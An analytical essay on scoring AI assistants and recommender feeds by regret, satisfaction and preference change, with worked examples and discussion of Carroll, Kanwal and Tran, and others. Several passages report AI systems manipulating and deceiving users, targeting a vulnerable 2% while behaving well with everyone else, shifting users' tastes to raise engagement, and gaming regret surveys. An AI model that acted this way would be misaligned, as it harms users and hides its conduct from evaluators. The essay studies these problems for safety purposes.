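The objection that follow-up is slow, expensive and noisy applies more to training an assistant than to evaluating one. Evaluation needs only a fairly small sample. If 10% of users regret following an assistant's advice, 2,000 answers from a random sample would usually give an estimate within about 1.3 percentage points. Training is much more demanding because the developer has to work out which of perhaps fifty replies led to the regret. Anderson and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes, such as scoring whether each reply encourages the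 user to consider the other person's perspective, or training a model to predict how a conversation will turn out. Developers would still need follow-up answers to check that these substitutes worked.

The more serious practical problem is that users who regret following the advice may be less likely to answer the follow-up. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users regret it, but only 5% of them reply, compared with 20% of the others. The company receives 5 answers expressing regret and 180 that don't, so it estimates a regret rate of 2.7% when the real figure is 10%. People who choose a coach that challenges them are also probably not the ones most at risk from flattery.

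Another objection is that companies could use wellbeing as an excuse to collect more data about people's lives. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-up should be voluntary and collect as little as possible, and that companies already optimise for engagement without checking its long-term effects. This is a good answer for a short survey, but it is less convincing for their suggestion that the assistant should also watch for patterns such as lost sleep, rising distress or dependence on it for ordinary decisions. The assistant would have to track very personal information across a conversation, and perhaps across many, to notice these patterns.

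They also consider the worry that an assistant trained for wellbeing would impose its makers' values. They say it helps to let users choose the mode and overrule the assistant, but accept that the default setting and the names of the modes can still steer people. For example, Marta might pick "coach" because it sounds admirable and then find that she only wanted a message written.

Delayed questions would reveal many regrets that immediate ratings miss, such as the regret Marta would feel if her sister stopped speaking to her. But they wouldn't reveal false beliefs that last. A man convinced by an assistant that his neighbours are spying on him could report a month later that he has no regrets and finally understands what is going on.

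### What developers have promised

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to change how it uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

The first promise deals with timing, but the company doesn't say how long it will wait or what it will ask. The promise still relies on satisfaction, so it wouldn't help the man who suspects his neighbours. Anderson and colleagues want more specific commitments, under which companies would disclose what each mode is optimised for, repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update, and publish how often the assistant endorses or disputes what users tell it. An outsider could then notice if a new version had become more flattering. Sharma and colleagues have published the prompts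 they used to classify conversations, so other companies could already run a similar check on their own assistants.

OpenAI's second promise is attractive because it leaves the decision to the user. But the participants who talked to a flattering assistant preferred it and trusted it more. Many people in Marta's position would use the extra control to ask for an assistant that takes their side.

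## How to score a system that changes its users

An assistant that always takes Marta's side may teach her to expect agreement. When she later rates a reply that mentions her sister's point of view, she will compare it with the replies she is used to, so the assistant's earlier behaviour will have influenced her rating. A feed can affect its own score in the same way, by changing what people choose, like and remember.

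This is a practical version of the objection that choice-based accounts are circular. The circularity here is causal rather than definitional, so researchers can measure some of it and sometimes correct for it.

### Higher scores without any benefit

Suppose a viewer picks a documentary 30% of the time when one is on her screen, but the app includes one on only a tenth of her screens. Documentaries then make up 3% of her choices. A company that treats that 3% as a measure of her taste will show her even fewer, and the figure will fall further. Dividing the number of documentaries she chose by the number of screens that included one gives 30% again. But this correction is impossible for a kind of film the app has never shown her.

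Flattery can raise satisfaction, as it did with the GPT-4o update, and so can lower expectations. After a month of dull videos, a viewer may give four stars to a video they would once have given three. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* notes that "placebo" controls, which let users feel in charge without improving anything, can also raise satisfaction.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. A company could easily overlook this in its averages. If the vulnerable 2% regretted 80% of their conversations and everyone else regretted 10%, the overall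 rate would be 11.4%.

A company can reduce regret by hiding the alternatives or by influencing what people remember. For the same week of use, an app would probably record less regret if it sent users a reel of the week's best clips just before a survey than if it sent them their total hours.

A system can increase the number of options its users find attractive by teaching them to want whatever is easy to supply. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to move users towards those tastes. Suppose an app has six Iranian films and a thousand prank videos. If a lover of Iranian cinema comes to prefer pranks, the app has far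 more that she wants to watch, even though its catalogue hasn't changed.

Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and changing the user is sometimes the easiest way to raise it. A system can therefore learn to change its users even if nobody at the company intends it to.

### Whose preferences should count

If a system has changed what someone wants, an evaluator has to decide which of that person's preferences to judge it by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Researchers often model an AI system as moving through a series of states and earning rewards from a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on $\theta$, the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge things.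 The model then includes the probability

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what the system does. An action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. The system's total score over $H$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

but the total is undefined until someone decides which $\theta$ to use at each step.

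In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he never wants to see them, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist he always does. Suppose we judge each step by Bob's preferences at that moment. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so the total is zero after two exposures and positive after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over long periods use roughly this standard.

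Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in the theories. But if he already believed them when developers recorded his preferences, the system would keep showing them to him and try to win him back whenever he began to doubt. This standard doesn't reliably stop a system from changing people either. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry, and he will then hate his life.

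Scoring a system by its user's final preferences gives it the most freedom to manipulate the user. For example, Alice might ask her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits, leaving her eating badly but content. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare replies after reading them, resembles scoring by final preferences.

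Another option is to score the system by the preferences the person would have developed without it. This allows for changes that come with age and experience, but it gives the system no credit for leading someone to better preferences. A language tutor whose pupil comes to love Portuguese poetry would be scored by the preferences the pupil would have had without the lessons. This option also doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the system. A stricter version allows only systems that leave people's preferences just as they would have been without them, and in most of the paper's examples the only such system is one that does nothing.

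Limiting a system to planning one step ahead doesn't solve the problem. Such a system has no incentive to convert Bob, since the first exposure lowers the score by 100. But it will use clickbait, which brings clicks immediately and loses users' trust later. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, but it can also learn that converting Bob raises the score over time.

An evaluator could instead pick one set of preferences as correct, such as those the person would have without cognitive biases. They would then have to defend that choice, and a system that serves those preferences may still lead the person away from them, as happened with Derek.

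Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule called ParetoUD. A system is acceptable only if every self the person could become would judge it at least as good as having no system. Among acceptable systems, the rule selects one that can't be made better for one self without being made worse for another. This protects Alice and Derek from every kind of unwelcome change, but it also rules out anything that even one possible self would object to, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing.

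They conclude that all eight standards either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. It may be impossible to tell from the numbers alone which standard is right. Bob's figures could equally describe a student who hates her first difficult novel and loves the next twenty, and most people would want her teacher to keep going. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with people whose moral judgements shift over time, suggests looking at what caused the shift. A new judgement deserves more weight if the person reached it by thinking through all the information than if they stopped paying attention to some of it.

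### A week with two feeds

The following figures are invented. They describe the average user's week with each of two video feeds.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 | 7 |
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Share of sessions later regretted | 40% | 10% |
| Sessions not regretted | 6 | 6.3 |
| Attractive options at the start and end of the week | 6, then 5 | 6, then 7 |

A company would launch A if it judged the feeds by choice or satisfaction, and B if it counted unregretted sessions or attractive options.

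B's lead in unregretted sessions is fragile. If A's users regretted 37% of their sessions instead of 40%, the two feeds would tie. The count also treats a regretted session as worthless. Suppose it is worth a fraction $f$ of an unregretted one. The totals are then

$$A: 6 + 4f, \qquad B: 6.3 + 0.7f,$$

and A is ahead whenever $f$ is more than $1/11$. Many regretted sessions are probably worth at least that much. The man who watched until eleven regretted most of his evening but was happy with the first hour. If regretted sessions do harm, on the other hand, B's lead grows. With $f$ at −0.5, A scores 4 and B scores 5.95. A survey that asks only whether people regret a session can't tell these cases apart, so the company should also ask which part they regret and how much it matters to them.

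According to the theory in *CHOICE*, regret doesn't turn a successful choice into a failure. If users chose all their sessions freely and got what they approved of beforehand, A has ten successes and B has seven. But Horn's second condition concerns the sessions' later effects. B's sessions plausibly meet it, because B's users have gained an attractive option and nothing suggests that they will choose less successfully in future. A's users have lost an attractive option, so A's sessions fail the condition unless the sessions make later choices more successful.

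A's makers could reply that their users will probably have ten more successful sessions next week. If this week's sessions cause that, successes rise while options fall, and Horn says his theory gives no clear answer in that kind of case. We don't find the makers' reply convincing, because any company could then defend its feed by making it habit-forming. Horn could answer that a strong enough habit makes the later choices unfree, but the company would then need a way to measure how free they were.

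The feeds also may not have caused the week's changes in option counts. Suppose exams began that week, and similar people who used neither feed went from six attractive options to four. Compared with them, A would have left its users with one more option and B with three more. A's sessions might then pass the second condition after all.

### Nine options or four

Suppose instead that A has changed what its users like. At the end of the week, they have nine attractive options by their new tastes but only four by their old ones. B's users have kept their old tastes and have seven attractive options. To compare the feeds fully, we also need to judge B's options by the tastes A instils, and to judge the options people would have had with neither feed.

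| What people have after a week with | Attractive by old tastes | Attractive by the tastes A instils |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feed | 6 | 3 |
| Feed A | 4 | 9 |
| Feed B | 7 | 3 |

Feed B scores seven and feed A scores four if we judge both by users' initial tastes, but A scores nine and B scores seven if we judge each feed by the tastes its users have at the end.

The result under the tastes people would have had anyway depends on how many would have changed without A. If a share $p$ would have acquired the new tastes, the averages are

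$$A: 4(1-p) + 9p = 4 + 5p, \qquad B: 7(1-p) + 3p = 7 - 4p.$$

A is better if more than a third of people would have acquired the new taste anyway. This could happen if the taste were for a sport whose world championship was about to start.

ParetoUD rejects A because someone with the old tastes would have four options with A and six with neither feed. B passes because it is better than neither feed by the old tastes and equally good by the new ones. But if B reduced the last figure in the table from 3 to 2, it would fail too, because it would offer one fewer option to someone with the new tastes, which B's users never develop. The company would then have no acceptable feed to launch, even though B would make its actual users better off.

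Horn's second condition depends on later tastes, as it did for the recruit who learns to love drill, so it uses the nine. A was the feed that reduced its users' options, but by this measure it seems to increase them because it changed their tastes. This is a serious problem for scoring feeds with Horn's theory. His first condition doesn't prevent it, because people can freely choose every video without choosing the tastes they end up with.

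Before new users start, the company could ask whether they would like to develop a taste for this kind of thing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent what people want their future preferences to be, but the company can ask about this in a survey. The nine would be much more believable if most of A's users had said they hoped to get into opera and the new options were operas. If they had hoped to watch fewer prank videos and the new options were pranks, the four would be the better figure. Some people can't say in advance whether they would welcome a change, because they don't yet know what the new taste is like. Their answers afterwards are still useful, provided they know how the feed changed and what it stopped showing them.

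### Getting figures worth comparing

To find out what the feeds did, the company needs to assign people at random to A, B or neither. Before and after the trial, everyone would say which items they want from a fixed list, including items that neither feed promotes. The change in answers from the group given neither feed would show how tastes were changing anyway, which is an estimate of $p$.

A group without the feed is harder to arrange than it sounds. As in the Facebook and Instagram experiments, the company may have to pay people to stay away, and many of them will switch to other apps. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest a recommender that picks items at random as an approximation to having none. They then measure how much more the chosen items are worth by the tastes a recommender has produced than by the tastes people would have had with random picks:

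$$D = \text{average over users of } \sum_t (v_t - w_t),$$

where $v_t$ is the value of the item chosen at step $t$ by the first set of tastes and $w_t$ is its value by the second. In simulations, their evaluation rated a recommender trained for long-term engagement 35% worse than a short-sighted one, which it rated 40% worse than one trained to avoid such shifts. The users were simulated, and the method also penalises harmless changes, as the paper acknowledges. But a company could use a large $D$ as a reason to investigate before launching.

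Trials that assign individuals to feeds also miss changes that affect everybody. If A becomes popular enough, video makers will produce more of what its users want, and people without A will find less of what they like. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) addresses this wider problem by studying how alignment works across a population, where connections between people matter as well as each person's preferences. Assigning whole towns or schools to each feed would partly solve the problem, but such trials need many more people.

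Some differences are much easier to detect than others. If the number of attractive options varies between users with a standard deviation of 3, the rule of thumb used earlier for life satisfaction suggests that about 36 people per feed would be enough to detect the original gap of two options. If weekly unregretted sessions vary with a standard deviation of 4, detecting a gap of 0.3 would take about 2,800 people per feed. A company that ran a small trial could easily miss that gap and honestly report that it found no difference in unregretted sessions.

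Regret surveys also have to account for when users are asked. Asking some users the next morning and others a month later would show whether reported regret changes with time. Users asked later have seen more of the consequences, but the feed has also had longer to influence them. Surveying different users each time is better than asking everyone twice, because asking can itself change the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite research in which people seem to construct their preferences as they respond, so the wording and order of questions affect the result. The company could also leave some users out of the survey and check whether they later behave differently from those surveyed.

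Many people won't answer. Suppose the regret rates of 40% for A and 10% for B come from answers about only 40% of sessions. A's true rate could then be anywhere from 16%, if users regretted none of the other sessions, to 76%, if they regretted all of them. For B, the range is 4% to 64%. These extremes are unlikely, but because the ranges overlap, the answers alone don't prove that A causes more regret. Offering a good payment to a random sample of the people who didn't reply would narrow both ranges and cost much less than following up with everyone.

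Whatever the company measures, it should keep one survey that it never uses for training. If A is trained to reduce predicted regret, it may learn to send the reel of clips instead of improving the week. A separate survey with different questions is more likely to detect this.

### One index

With reliable figures, the company still has to decide between a feed that does better on two measures and a feed that does better on two others. It could add everything into a single index. For example, it might give one point for each session and each star of the average rating, subtract half a point for each regretted session, and add $k$ points for each attractive option gained. With the original figures, in which A's users go from six options to five, the scores are

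$$A: 10 + 4.2 - 0.5 \times 4 - k = 12.2 - k, \qquad B: 7 + 3.9 - 0.5 \times 0.7 + k = 10.55 + k.$$

If an option is worth half a point, A wins by 11.7 to 11.05. If it is worth a full point, B wins by 11.55 to 11.2.

An index is useful because ranking software needs a single order in which to show videos. A company that launches products already trades these things off, whether or not it writes the weights down. Publishing the weights would let outsiders see that A wins only if an attractive option is valued at less than about 0.83 of a session.

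But an index also lets a company make up for harm on one measure with gains on another, and the easiest gains may be artificial. Suppose an option is worth a full point and A changes its users' tastes as before. A scores 10.2 and loses when judged by their old tastes, but scores 15.2 and wins easily when judged by their new ones. Training a system to raise this index would strongly reward it for changing tastes, and a higher weight on options, which was meant to protect users, would increase that reward.

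### One main measure with limits

The company could also maximise one measure while keeping the others within limits. It might pick the feed with the most sessions, provided that users regret no more than 25% of them. That would rule out A, however high its ratings, so the company would choose B. Limits can also protect people whose results are hidden by an average. If the limit on regret applied to each group of users separately, a system that manipulated a vulnerable 2% would fail, as long as the company could identify the group. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to people other than the user, and on differences in which groups an assistant affirms or challenges.

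Kanwal and Tran propose a design of this kind for systems that influence what people want. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and argue that influence is unavoidable and not always bad. Their system would aim to increase its best estimate of the person's wellbeing, within five limits. It must not cause too much conflict between the person's immediate wants and deeper values. At the end, the person must look back and endorse what happened. The system must not change their preferences too much or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

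The limits should be used together. Alice is content with her junk food and would endorse what her assistant did, so asking her to look back on it wouldn't protect her. The limit on influence might, and so might the limit on false beliefs if the assistant had told her that her diet was harmless.

The limit on influence shows how much depends on details. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance at time $t$ between the person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under some baseline, Kanwal and Tran require

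$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every } t.$$

Kanwal and Tran describe the second condition as a limit on how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far preferences are from the baseline, however slowly they got there. The first condition adds up the distance at every step, so a lasting change keeps using up the budget. If the distance is added weekly, someone who comes to love Portuguese poetry and stays one unit from the baseline would exceed a budget of 50 within a year. A different baseline could prevent this. For education, they suggest the baseline might be what a human tutor would do, in which case a love of poetry that a good tutor would also have inspired would not count against the budget. They leave open the choice of baseline, the size of each limit and most of the methods of measurement.

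Limits also make small differences decisive. A feed with 24.9% regret passes and one with 25.1% fails, although no survey is that precise. A company that maximises sessions has no reason to stay far below the limit, so B's makers could let regret rise from 10% to 25% if that brought in more sessions. Raising the limit to 45% would make A the winner, so whoever sets the limit can decide the result, just as whoever sets the weights in an index can.

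### Separate reports

The company could also publish all the figures separately. A parent who worries about regret and a commuter who wants to pass the time could then reach different conclusions about the same two feeds, and both could be right. Separate figures also make it harder to hide a change in users' tastes, because the company would have to report both the nine and the four for A.

This is the most honest way to describe the evidence, but somebody still has to decide which feed to launch. Without a rule for deciding, the choice may go to whoever argues best, and people under pressure to increase revenue will tend to focus on A's higher number of sessions. A long list of results also makes it easy to advertise only the favourable ones.

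We would report the measures separately when describing a system, but use one main measure with limits when deciding whether to launch it. For a feed, the main measure could be the number of sessions that people are still glad of a month later. One limit could be that users must have at least as many options that appeal to their original tastes as similar people without the feed. System A would fail this limit, with four such options against six, unless its users had said in advance that they wanted the new tastes. This rule is stricter than an index and will sometimes block a feed that people would have grown to love. It is still much less cautious than ParetoUD, because it doesn't require the approval of possible future selves that users never become. Kanwal and Tran's suggestion that requirements should grow with a system's influence also seems sensible, since a recipe app that people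 open once a month doesn't need a month-long trial of their tastes.

### Who sets the weights

A company has an interest in generous limits and a high weight for sessions. It should at least fix both before it sees any results, because anyone who has seen the figures for A and B can choose a $k$ that makes their preferred system win.

Letting users set the weights is more attractive, but a system can influence those as well. After a few months, A's users may care more about having plenty to watch and less about what they missed. The company could avoid this by asking people before it assigns them to a feed, but they would then answer without having experienced either one, which is a real loss if one of the feeds teaches people something worth knowing. It could instead ask both new and established users and compare their weights. If the two groups agree, the company can use their weights with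 some confidence, and if they don't, the feed may be changing what users value as well as how well it scores.

People who never use the system have a stake in it too, such as the friends of someone who leaves Instagram and the makers of the videos. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* describes one way to consult more widely. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, asked roughly 40 people from those organisations to choose a type of recommender, rate how important various values were for it, and then discuss the values in small groups. The exercise was useful for drawing up a list, but its participants were professionals with an interest in recommenders. A randomly chosen panel of the public would be more representative, and it could hear from both established users and people who had given up the feed. The panel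 would still need someone from outside the company to explain the figures.
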